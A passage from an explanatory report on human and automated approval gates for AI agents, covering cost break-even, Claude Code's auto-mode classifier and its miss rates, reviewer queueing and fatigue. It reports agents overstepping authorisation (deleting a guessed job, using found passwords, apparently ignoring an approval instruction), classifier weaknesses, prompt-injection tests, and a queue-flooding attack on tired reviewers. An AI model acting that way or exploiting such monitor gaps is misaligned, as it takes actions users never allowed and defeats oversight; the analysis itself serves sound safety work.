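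The reviews cost $1,000 a day and the false refusals cost about $899 (999 × 0.03 × $30), so the gate costs about $1,900 a day. A perfect reviewer would prevent a loss of $20,000, so the gate breaks even at a catch rate of about 9.5 percent ($1,900 ÷ $20,000).

Even the 13.6 percent that Anthropic's testers managed would be enough here, leaving a gain of about $820 a day. A poor reviewer can be worth having if the loss is large and reviews are cheap, but the result is sensitive to the inputs:

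| Change to the example | Daily cost of the gate | Break-even catch rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| No change | $1,899 | 9.5% |
| Each review costs $5 | $5,899 | 29.5% |
| The reviewer wrongly refuses 10% of harmless actions | $3,997 | 20.0% |
| A harmful action appears only once in ten days | $1,900 | 95.0% |
| A spending limit caps the loss at $1,500 | $1,899 | Impossible |

A $5 review might still be the better choice. It costs $4,000 more a day than a $1 review, so it is worth the extra money if the longer review raises the catch rate by more than 20 percentage points. With the spending limit, however, even a perfect reviewer costs more than the losses they prevent.

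Better software makes harmful actions rarer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is significantly less likely than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions such as unauthorised transactions. When harmful actions are rarer, a reviewer must catch a larger share of them for the approval gate to be worthwhile, but will probably catch a smaller share. An organisation should therefore redo the break-even calculation when it changes the model.

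The company should also do this calculation separately for each kind of action. Suppose the harmful action in the example is always among the 100 daily payments to new or changed accounts. A gate on those payments alone costs about $189 a day and breaks even at a catch rate of just under 1 percent. The company would have to be fairly sure that the other 900 payments are safe, since nobody would review them.

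In practice, the base rate and the loss are usually guesses. The break-even rate is still useful because people can debate whether a reviewer would reach it. A gate that has to catch 95 percent of harmful actions to break even is probably a waste of money. If catching 1 percent is enough, the gate is probably worthwhile even if the guesses are rough.

### Where expected loss is the wrong measure

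When a benefits office stops a payment by mistake, the family bears the harm, so an office that counted only its own costs might conclude that no approval gate is worth the expense. Including the family's loss in the calculation solves part of the problem. But if the family has a right to have a person consider their case, the office owes them that review even if it prevents no errors, and saving money elsewhere doesn't make up for denying it.

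Expected loss also works badly for catastrophes. Suppose one action in ten million causes a loss of $10 million. The expected loss is $1 per action, less than the $1.90 that the gate in the example costs, so by the formula the gate isn't worth adding, even with a perfect reviewer. Yet at 1,000 actions a day, the company has about a 3.6 percent chance each year of losing $10 million. If that loss would bankrupt the company, it can't count on recovering the money in other years.

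Nobody can reliably estimate in advance a rate of harm as low as one in ten million, and a reviewer is likely to miss harm that rare. For potential catastrophes, the company should block the action or cap the loss if it can, and use human approval as an additional safeguard.

### Approving a plan or each action

An agent with a thirty-step task could ask for approval of the whole plan before it starts, or of each action before taking it. A plan is short, and reviewing it lets the user spot a misunderstanding before the agent has done any work.

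An agent may not follow the plan a user approved. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people use existing agents. The most frequent error was a mismatch between what the agent described and what it did. In one travel booking, the agent listed the action "click July 4th", but the screen showed July 9th selected. Approving a plan to travel on 4 July would not have prevented this error.

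Approving each action lets the user see the actual date, amount or recipient, but it produces many more requests, and a single step can look harmless out of context. A sensible combination is for the user to approve the plan and for the agent to run the reversible steps, then ask again before an irreversible action or when it departs from the plan.

Users can also write rules in advance. In Yan's experiment, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, such rules blocked less overreach than approval of each action or review by a model, perhaps because it is hard to foresee what an agent will try. Salerno and colleagues also advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue. They want users to be able to refuse one action without ruling out a whole approach. For example, a user who refuses to let an agent delete one file may still want it to be able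 to delete others.

Zhou and colleagues also studied how often an agent should stop to let its user check progress. Most agents they reviewed finished the whole task before the user checked it. Seven of the eight people they watched disliked this. When the result was wrong, people usually went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest.

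Their model selects the checkpoints that minimise the user's total time. For each possible position of the next check, it adds together the time needed to confirm the result and the expected time spent on errors. The expected time depends on how likely the first error is to occur at each step since the last check, and on how long it would take the user to find the error and the agent to redo the work. The calculation runs backwards from the end of the task, so that each choice takes the best later choices into account.

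Frequent checks waste time if the agent is usually right, but with infrequent checks, an early error can spoil the steps after it and waste the time spent on them. An agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes ten steps without an error only about 35 percent of the time. The model's checks are also unevenly spaced. In a five-step example, the first two steps succeed 70 percent of the time and the others 85 or 90 percent. A user who has verified the third step doesn't need to check again until the fifth.

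Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 participants, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant did every task both with the model's intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.5 percent, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Each check was also 38 percent quicker because participants had fewer steps to think back over.

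The benefit of intermediate checks depended on where the error occurred. They cut task time by about 29 percent when the error came early and by about 2 percent when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 percent when it came late.

These results provide little evidence about how well people catch rare harmful errors. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to look carefully. The model also counts only time, so it treats a wrong item in a cart and an email to the wrong person as equally serious if they take equally long to redo. Most participants agreed that the intermediate checks helped prevent harmful errors, but the experiment did not measure harm. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, regardless of how accurate the agent is assumed to be. For now, their model can help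 save work on long tasks, but an organisation still has to decide separately which actions need an approval gate.

### How OpenAI and AWS sort actions

OpenAI sorted Operator's tasks and actions by how severe the possible harm was and how easily someone could reverse it. The agent was supposed to ask the user before making a purchase or sending an email. On sensitive sites, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. Operator refused some tasks outright, including stock trades and, OpenAI said at launch, decisions on job applications.

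The Amazon Web Services guide *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* uses similar criteria and recommends three tiers: autonomous, notify and approve.

| What happens | OpenAI's Operator | AWS guide |
|---|---|---|
| The action goes ahead | Intermediate steps, such as adding to a cart | Low-risk, reversible actions |
| It goes ahead with a person aware of it | Actions on sensitive sites, in watch mode | Medium-risk actions |
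| It waits for approval | Purchases, emails, deletions | High-risk or irreversible actions |
| The system refuses it | Bank transactions, stock trades, decisions on job applications | Actions that violate a policy |

The two schemes differ more in how they make the agent stop. OpenAI trained Operator to ask for confirmation, so the user had no gate when it failed to ask. In a test with 607 tasks, Operator asked 92 percent of the time when it should have. In another test, it refused 94 percent of the tasks it was supposed to refuse.

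OpenAI also states that confirmations reduced the risk from the agent's mistakes by approximately 90 percent, which seems optimistic. If the agent asks for confirmation 92 percent of the time, users would have to catch about 98 percent of the mistakes it shows them to achieve that reduction. If they caught only 14 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, the reduction would be about 13 percent. Operator's users may well do better than the testers because they know what they wanted to buy, but a 98 percent catch rate would be exceptional.

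AWS recommends enforcing the tiers at a gateway that every action has to pass before the agent can carry it out. The agent then can't skip the approval by ignoring an instruction, as the Replit agent apparently did. The gateway will still let a dangerous action through if someone has put it in the wrong tier. OpenAI has moved in the same direction and now tells developers to build controls into the application and the agent's environment, as well as into the model's instructions.

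AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* describes two ways of asking for approval in Bedrock Agents, its service for building agents. The example is an assistant that books time off for employees. With one of them, "user confirmation", the developer chooses which functions need approval. The assistant can look up an employee's remaining days without asking, but before it books any, the employee sees the details and presses "confirm" or "reject". If the employee confirms, the assistant makes the booking.

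With "return of control", the agent prepares the request and passes it to the company's application, which carries it out. The application can show the employee an editable form, so someone who notices that their leave starts on a Sunday can change the date instead of starting again. AWS notes that the application can also run its own checks or reject the request. Developers set this up for a whole group of actions, and it takes more work.

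In the AWS example, an employee asks for three days off, and the agent confirms that the employee has five left. If the employee then changes the request to 100 days, the agent doesn't check again, and the system that records the leave has to reject the request. User confirmation avoids this problem because the employee can't change anything after the check. Return of control is more convenient when requests often need small corrections, provided the application repeats the checks.

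In both cases, the employee who made the request also approves it. They can tell whether the assistant has understood the dates, but a manager has to decide whether the team can spare the employee that week.

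## Using automated checks for routine approvals

Most actions in a pipeline are too routine to be worth a person's attention, and an automated check can decide whether to approve them. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, because Anthropic has published its design and error rates, and outside researchers have tested it.

### How auto mode sorts actions

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes an auto mode in which a model called the classifier judges the agent's actions. The classifier sees only some of what the agent does.

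The agent can use a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files or searching text, without a check. Users can add permissions of their own, but auto mode suspends any that are broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because the commands that can do the most damage would otherwise bypass the classifier. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder without a check, because developers can inspect and reverse the changes with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of a project. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. A payment company could similarly let its software look up suppliers and edit draft transfers freely, and check only what leaves the company.

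The classifier checks each action against more than twenty rules, which prohibit things like mass deletion, disabling logs and sending internal data outside. It then looks for exceptions and for evidence that the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block the deletion, because the job might belong to someone else.

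The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a bad action. It also doesn't read the results of earlier actions, since a web page or file may contain planted instructions. Without those results, it can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up. Anthropic also tested a version that couldn't see the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had clearly asked for.

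When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user how to proceed. If no user is present, it ends the session. Because this rule counts only blocked actions, it doesn't catch dangerous ones that the classifier allows.

### Two stages, two kinds of error

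The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, without reasoning, and leans towards blocking. The second looks again at whatever the first flagged, with the same information, and reasons before it decides. Anthropic's engineering report gives these error rates:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | False refusals | 8.5% | 0.4% |
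| 52 real "overeager" actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user allowed, for example by using a password it happened to find.

The second stage checks only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can release those but can't catch dangerous actions that the first stage missed. It lowers the false refusal rate when it releases harmless actions, but raises the miss rate if it releases a dangerous one. On the 10,000 real actions, the first stage wrongly flagged about 850, and the second released all but about 40 of them.

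The value of that exchange depends on how often the agent proposes harmful actions. Suppose it proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. At the published rates, the second stage lets through about one more harmful action and prevents about 810 false refusals. If 100 of the actions were harmful, it would let through about ten more and prevent about 800 false refusals. For ordinary programming, the exchange is probably worth it in the first case but might not be in the second.

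A false refusal also does less harm here than at a human gate, because the agent usually has to retry only once, while a supplier whose payment is refused may wait days. But false refusals count towards the limit of twenty. With the first stage alone, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach that limit after about 235 actions, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. Without the second stage, auto mode would bring back many of the interruptions it was meant to remove.

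The 17 percent is much less certain than the 0.4 percent. It corresponds to about nine misses in 52, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. (The first stage's 6.6 percent isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, which Anthropic doesn't explain. It may be an average over several runs.)

Some doubts would remain even with more cases of the same kind. The 52 cases come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and to compare designs, which tends to make results look better than they would on new cases. Its employees may also give their agents clearer instructions or riskier work than other people do.

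### Misreading the user's permission

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history, which the request didn't mention. In other cases, the user had approved one similar action earlier, and the classifier treated this as standing permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

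The payment pipeline could have the same problem. A manager writes "sort out the overdue invoices", and the agent prepares a transfer to a supplier that changed its bank account yesterday. A check can classify new accounts as risky and still count the manager's message as permission to pay. Rereading the message won't help much, because the manager wasn't thinking about new accounts when writing it. But the manager could say in seconds whether to pay the new account, so unclear permission is a good reason to ask a person.

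Anthropic has since stopped letting the classifier decide whether the user has given permission for some actions. Under the "hard deny" rules that Anthropic described in August 2026, the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The rules will block some legitimate requests, but they also prevent the classifier from approving a leak because it misread a message.

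### The stress test that found an 81 percent miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) was the first independent evaluation of auto mode. The researchers wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the extent of the action or the risk was not. The requests covered four maintenance tasks: deleting old project branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing old files. The agent made 253 changes in response, and auto mode missed 81 percent of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

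Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the underlying counts. Combining them with the paper's percentages separates the actions that reached the classifier from the file edits that auto mode allows by design:

| | Unauthorised, blocked | Unauthorised, allowed | Authorised, blocked | Authorised, allowed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Judged by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
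| Edits inside the project | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

The edits account for part of the gap between the 81 and 17 percent miss rates. Auto mode treats them as low-risk, so 51 of the 115 misses never reached the classifier. Excluding the edits, the miss rate is still 70 percent, far higher than chance could produce if the true rate were 17 percent.

The rest of the gap probably comes from the choice of cases. Ji and colleagues made every request ambiguous on purpose, while Anthropic collected actions from ordinary work that someone had already recognised as a problem. Ji and colleagues say their result reflects a different workload and do not claim it contradicts Anthropic's. Neither figure is the miss rate for all users, which would depend on how often they give vague instructions.

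The table shows that the classifier blocked 30 percent of the unauthorised actions it judged and 32 percent of the authorised ones, which is more worrying than the 81 percent. On these requests, a block carried almost no information about whether the user had given permission. The classifier seems to have responded to how dangerous an action looked instead. Machine Heart reports that false refusals rose from 9 to 35 percent when the request mentioned a high-risk environment, and that auto mode missed more of the narrow actions than of the sweeping ones.

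The test covered only four tasks, a small sample of what agents do. It also relied on a Claude model to label actions as authorised or not, although people verified the labels. The test predates the changes Anthropic announced in August.

Vague requests are a problem for agents as well as for the checks on them. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, tested agents with approval switched off on 69 maintenance tasks, each worded in 32 ways. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 56 to 68 percent of runs, depending on the agent and model. Unclear references such as "the old one" caused most of the wrong choices. The agents were barely more hesitant when the wording made the possible damage larger.

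### When the command doesn't show its effect

Even when a user's request is clear, an automated check may not be able to judge the resulting command from its text alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out temporary build files and rebuild a program. The same "clean" command deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because a file in each project defines what the command does.

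In a comparison of auto mode with running an agent without any approval, harm occurred in 14.8 percent of 682 programming tasks with auto mode and 19.7 percent without approval. On 102 tasks where the danger lay in a tool that the command ran, harm occurred in 62.7 and 71.6 percent. That difference is nine tasks and could be due to chance. The classifier was an OpenAI model and the agent was a Chinese one, GLM-5.3-Flash, so these aren't error rates for the product as Anthropic runs it. The agent also ran in different software when it had no approval step.

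Wu and colleagues also built an alternative called Caper. It runs each command in an isolated copy of the project with the network switched off, then gives a model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise it restores the earlier state. The harm rate fell to 6.7 percent on the first set of tasks and 7.8 percent on the second, where Caper blocked only 1 percent of matching tasks with a harmless tool. Without the report, the same model allowed harm in 17.6 percent of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless ones.

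Making a check stricter reduces misses but increases false refusals, while giving it better evidence can reduce both. Wu and colleagues designed Caper and one of the two test sets, so an independent test would be useful. The method also can't cover every action. A company can rehearse a file deletion on a copy, but it can't test a bank transfer by sending it. Wu and colleagues still recommend human review when the stakes are high.

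A company can, however, test a payment check on transfers that its agent never proposed. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this by giving a check both the correct action for an ordinary task and wrong versions of it. In one task, a landlord's notice raises the rent from 1,100 to 1,200. Auto mode allowed the change to 1,200 and refused changes to 0 and 0.01. One other system allowed every amount offered, and another refused even the correct one. A single rent payment doesn't establish an error rate, but the method measures both wrong actions allowed and correct actions refused.

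Anthropic has also paid outside companies to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied artificial attacks, and Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent across all the attacks, including some that Anthropic never saw. Trajectory Labs tested whether planted instructions could hijack the agent, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. However, fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeded against the same models with no safeguards, so this result is weaker evidence for the check than it appears.

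### From option to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as an optional research preview for customers on the Team plan. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans, unless a user or administrator had fixed another setting. Enterprise customers still had to opt in. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default the following week in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

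In the experiment that Anthropic cited for the August change, auto mode caught 89 percent of dangerous commands and human testers caught 13.6 percent. This result is consistent with the stress test, because the experiment used clearly dangerous commands, while the hard part of the stress test was knowing what the user had allowed.

The August announcement also advises users to keep personally reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems. The earlier engineering report says auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on such systems. But a default mostly affects people who never change their settings, and some of them will work on live systems without having read the advice.

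An organisation can still require human approval for chosen actions. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, rules that block an action or require a prompt apply before the classifier evaluates the action. A company could let auto mode handle everyday commands but require a person's approval for every release to its live website.

Rule-based checks work only where a fixed pattern can identify the action. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code in a project file and found that built-in rules could enforce fewer than one in six. A rule can block a named command or folder, but enforcing "never commit secrets" requires recognising a secret. In practice, a model or a person has to judge instructions like that.

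### Decisions that a check can't make

Someone has to choose how many misses to accept in return for fewer false refusals. Auto mode's balance may be sensible for a programmer working on a personal project. A benefits office that used a similar check to decide when to stop housing benefit would have to weigh public money lost to overpayments against the harm to families left unable to pay their rent. Better accuracy wouldn't settle that choice, because people who agree on the facts can still disagree about which error is worse. The office would have to make the choice and be able to defend it to the families, even if the check then applied it thousands of times.

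An automated check also can't be held accountable for what it allows. Its log may record which rule it applied and why, but a model can't compensate people harmed by a bad decision or be dismissed for it. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) lists "who is accountable when an agent acts" among six questions an organisation should settle when deciding whether and how to adopt the tool. If nobody has settled it, replacing human approval with an automated check removes the one person identified as responsible for the decision.

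## Reviewer capacity, delay and cost

An automated check leaves some requests for a person to decide, and that person can review only a limited number per hour. Waiting times rise steeply as the hourly number of requests nears that limit. If it exceeds the limit, either the queue keeps growing or the reviewer reads less of each request.

### How waiting time grows

Suppose one clerk can review an average of 60 transfers an hour. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for the average time a transfer spends at the gate, from its arrival until the clerk decides:

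**W = 1 / (μ − λ)**

W is the time in hours, μ is the number of transfers the clerk can review in an hour, and λ is the number that arrive in an hour.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of the clerk's time in use | Average time at the gate | Average number at the gate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 17% | 1.2 minutes | 0.2 |
| 50 | 83% | 6 minutes | 5 |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes | 19 |
| 60 or more | 100% | No stable average | Keeps growing |

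Raising arrivals from 50 to 57 an hour gives the clerk 14 percent more work but makes each transfer take more than three times as long. The clerk can't use idle time to review transfers that haven't arrived yet. When ten transfers arrive at once, the clerk clears the backlog with spare capacity, which is ten reviews an hour at 50 arrivals and three at 57. At 70 arrivals an hour there is no spare capacity, and about 80 transfers are still waiting at the end of an eight-hour day.

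The formula assumes that transfers arrive at random at a steady average rate, and that review times vary, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that the clerk takes transfers in order of arrival and works without breaks, that nobody withdraws a request, and that the queue has been running long enough for the average wait to stabilize. If every review took exactly one minute, the average at 57 arrivals would be about 10.5 minutes instead of 20. If the software sent all the night's invoices at nine in the morning, the waits would be longer.

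Careful review delays transfers by more than the extra time the clerk spends reading. If 30 transfers arrive an hour and each review takes one minute, a transfer spends an average of two minutes at the gate. If reviews take 90 seconds, the clerk can do only 40 an hour and the average rises to six minutes.

Sending the clerk slightly fewer requests shortens the delay considerably. If the pipeline proposes 570 transfers an hour and escalates 10 percent of them, the clerk gets 57 requests an hour. Lowering the escalation rate to 9 percent cuts the average time per request from 20 minutes to about seven.

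### Several reviewers, priorities and batches

Adding a second clerk to a shared queue of 57 transfers an hour cuts the average time per transfer from 20 minutes to about 1.3. Sharing the queue matters because neither clerk sits idle while a transfer waits for the other. If 114 transfers arrive each hour, the average is about ten minutes with one shared queue, compared with 20 minutes if each clerk has a separate queue of 57.

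Requiring both clerks to sign every transfer adds no capacity, since each must then review all of them. With 57 arriving an hour, a transfer would take more than 20 minutes on average, because it has to wait for the later signature.

Putting urgent requests first moves the delay to other requests. Suppose a tenth of the 57 transfers are urgent and the clerk always takes those next. The urgent transfers spend about two minutes at the gate, and the rest spend about 22. If the queue is overloaded, the clerk may never reach the ordinary transfers, and people who notice this will start marking everything urgent.

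Reviewers should order requests by how much would be lost by delaying them. Danger alone is a poor reason to put a request first, because a transfer can't do any harm while it waits for approval. A payment that earns a discount until five o'clock should go ahead of a larger, riskier one due next week. The riskier payment may be better left until the next morning, when the reviewer is fresh.

A reviewer can also work in batches. If the clerk opens the queue every two hours, a transfer waits an hour on average before anyone looks at it, but the clerk has fewer interruptions and sees similar requests side by side. Thirty transfers to the same unknown account are much easier to notice in one list than spread over a day. But a list makes it easy to select everything and approve it with one click, so each transfer should still need its own decision.

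### When nobody answers

Requests can also wait past a time limit. In the simple queue above, fewer than 1 percent of transfers take longer than 30 minutes when 50 arrive an hour, but about 22 percent do when 57 arrive. If the software sends a transfer after half an hour without an answer, this modest rise in traffic means that up to a fifth of the payments go out unreviewed, even if nobody changes a setting.

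If no one answers a request for an irreversible action before the deadline, the system should refuse it. The company can resubmit a payment that expired, but it can't recover one that went to a fraudster. Automatically approving unanswered requests would also give fraudsters a reason to keep the clerk busy or send an invoice on a Friday evening.

An expiry date also stops reviewers from approving outdated requests. A transfer prepared on Monday may be wrong by Friday because the company has paid the invoice another way or the supplier has withdrawn it. If someone still wants the payment, the pipeline should prepare it again from current information.

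An agent that automatically resubmits every expired request will lengthen the queue that caused those requests to expire. The log should record expiries separately from refusals, since counting them together would inflate the apparent catch rate of a reviewer who was absent.

For some actions, refusing has consequences that can't be undone, while approving doesn't. If software proposes disconnecting a server that is leaking customer data and nobody answers, the leak continues. The organisation should have a second person on call for such requests and decide beforehand what happens if that person doesn't answer either. If the action is reversible, it can usually go ahead and someone can be told, as in the middle tier of the AWS guide.

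### A reviewer who tires

In the queueing formula, the clerk is as careful with the three hundredth transfer of the day as with the first. Real reviewers, however, can keep a queue short by reading less, and an organisation that monitors only waiting times would not notice the resulting fall in the catch rate.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate. The simulation used 125 possible actions by a programming agent, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counted the last two groups (83 actions) as dangerous. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold went ahead, and the rest went to the simulated reviewer.

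The reviewer in the model catches every dangerous action up to a set capacity. Each request beyond that lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20 percent. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches that minimum at the 65th request.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through when everything is escalated |
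|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Dangerous actions go ahead unseen when the escalation rate is low, but when it is very high, the reviewer is worn out by the time many of them arrive, so the fewest get through at a rate somewhere in between. Turan also calculated the best threshold assuming no fatigue, counting a missed "block" action as 50 times as bad as a needless escalation. The best policy was to escalate almost everything, so leaving out fatigue can lead to the wrong design.

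Turan's study is a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, and the finding that full escalation is worse follows from that assumption. TheSIMULATION also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which Turan acknowledges is optimistic. Anthropic's testers also seemed to catch less late in a session, but they missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start. The formula counts requests but ignores the time and rest between them, so 125 requests in an hour tire the reviewer as much as 125 in a week.

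Turan's best escalation rate of 64 percent does not necessarily suit other pipelines. Two thirds of the actions in the study were dangerous by design, so a policy that escalated much less would have let many dangerous actions through. In a payment pipeline where 1 percent of transfers are harmful, the best rate would probably be far lower.

The labels are also uncertain. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The cautious reviewer labeled 45 of the actions safe, while the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe. Agreement among the three reviewers was moderate, and their majority verdict matched Turan's own label 74 percent of the time.

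Turan limits the argument to decisions where "risky" is a matter of judgement. This excludes bank fraud, where the truth usually comes out and an organisation can measure whether the person or the software is better. A payment clerk could tire too, but the company would be able to find out.

In the same model, an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones submitted only to fill the queue. When the system escalated 88 percent of routine actions, hiding the malicious action among 50 harmless ones got it approved 40 percent of the time. When the system escalated 26 percent, the attack didn't work until there were about 100 harmless actions, enough to send the reviewer roughly 25, which was the reviewer's capacity. With 250 harmless actions, the attack succeeded about 80 percent of the time under either policy. A fraudster could try this by sending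 dozens of small, genuine-looking invoices before a large fraudulent one. Escalating fewer actions tires the reviewer less, but it helps only if the malicious action is still escalated.

### Standing allow-rules

People who receive too many approval requests can also arrange to stop receiving them. Claude Code users switch prompts off in a quarter of interactive sessions. They can also write a standing allow-rule, which approves every future command that fits a pattern. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

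Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5 percent of users have rules that allow any shell command, and another 43 percent allow anything run through a programming language such as Python, which can delete files or send data as easily as a shell command can. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule removed most of the gate, but if they cover only users with rules, about half did.

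A narrow rule that removes repetitive prompts can be sensible. A developer who runs the same tests forty times a day learns nothing from the fortieth prompt, and removing it leaves more attention for the others. The figures also don't prove that overload caused the rules, since some users may simply dislike prompts. However, Anthropic reports that Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted automated approval because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks.

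The payment clerk might have a button marked "always approve this supplier". Pressing it is reasonable after a year of correct invoices, but the resulting rule would also approve the first invoice with a fraudster's account number. The rule would be safer if it covered one supplier, one bank account and a maximum amount, and lapsed when any of them changed. It should also expire after a few months, because the person who created it may have forgotten it exists.

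### What oversight costs

In some pipelines, people cost more than the software they supervise. McKinsey's guide *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75 percent of the variable cost of running an AI agent for customer service in banking. Tokens, the units of text for which AI companies charge, make up only 20 to 25 percent. Halving the cost of oversight would therefore cut the variable cost by 35 to 37.5 percent, compared with 10 to 12.5 percent from halving the price of tokens.

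The estimate describes a type of agent rather than one McKinsey measured, and the guide gives no method or sample. The estimate also excludes fixed costs, such as computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. Oversight would presumably be a smaller share of the cost for code generation, where an agent uses far more tokens.

Other numbers in the guide give a very rough estimate of what one review costs. In McKinsey's example, an agent that signs up 2,500 new customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the number of customers adds about $5,000, or $2 per extra customer. If oversight accounts for almost three quarters of that $2, and people review 10 to 20 percent of cases, as McKinsey expects for new bank customers, each review costs about $7 to $15.

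The earlier break-even example assumed that each review costs $1. At $7 a review, the reviewer in that example would have to catch about 40 percent of harmful actions to justify the gate, and at $15 about 80 percent. A gate on every action could easily cost more than it saves.

Automation can save money even when human oversight makes up a large share of the cost. In McKinsey's illustration of opening a bank account, two to four teams of people oversee five to seven agents, and the total cost per customer falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30. McKinsey advises companies to focus on reducing exceptions and simplifying review rather than on the price of the model.

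People also spend time waiting for approval or answering prompts. Anthropic found that, among customers on its Team and Enterprise plans, users of auto mode completed about 25 percent more pull requests, or proposed code changes. This doesn't establish that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose the mode themselves and Anthropic describes no adjustment for that. Developers who already used agents heavily had the most to gain from fewer prompts and would probably have produced more pull requests anyway. People working on sensitive systems, where changes are slower, had more reason to keep approving by hand.

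A company could get a better estimate by assigning auto mode to some of its teams at random. The change of default in August 2026 moved many users who had made no choice, so Anthropic could also compare their output before and after. Either way, the number of pull requests is an imperfect measure, since one large change can be worth more than five small ones and some changes have to be reversed.

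### External approval of software changes

Software companies used approval gates for many years before AI agents arrived. Many require a senior manager or a change advisory board (a committee from outside the team) to approve a change before it reaches customers. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme now part of Google, surveys people who build and run software about these practices.

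DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* found that respondents whose organisations required this kind of approval were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest of four performance groups. Teams in that group typically released software between once a month and once every six months, and 46 to 60 percent of their changes caused a problem that needed fixing, compared with at most 15 percent in the other three groups. DORA also tested whether formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes, its main purpose, and found no evidence that it was.

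According to DORA, slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them together. If a board meets once a week, a change waits three or four days on average for the meeting, and a dozen others may go out with it. A larger release has more ways to fail, and the change that caused a failure is harder to find. DORA reports that its data supported this explanation.

Almost 1,000 people answered the survey. DORA recruited them through mailing lists, social media and its own and its sponsors' contacts, and asked them to pass the survey on (snowball sampling). The survey probably reached few organisations unfamiliar with DevOps, an approach in which developers and operations staff share responsibility for releasing software. Respondents estimated their own failure rates. According to DORA's *Survey Questions*, they also rated how far they agreed with two statements about approval: that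 a senior manager must approve all significant changes, and that an external body must approve changes to live systems.

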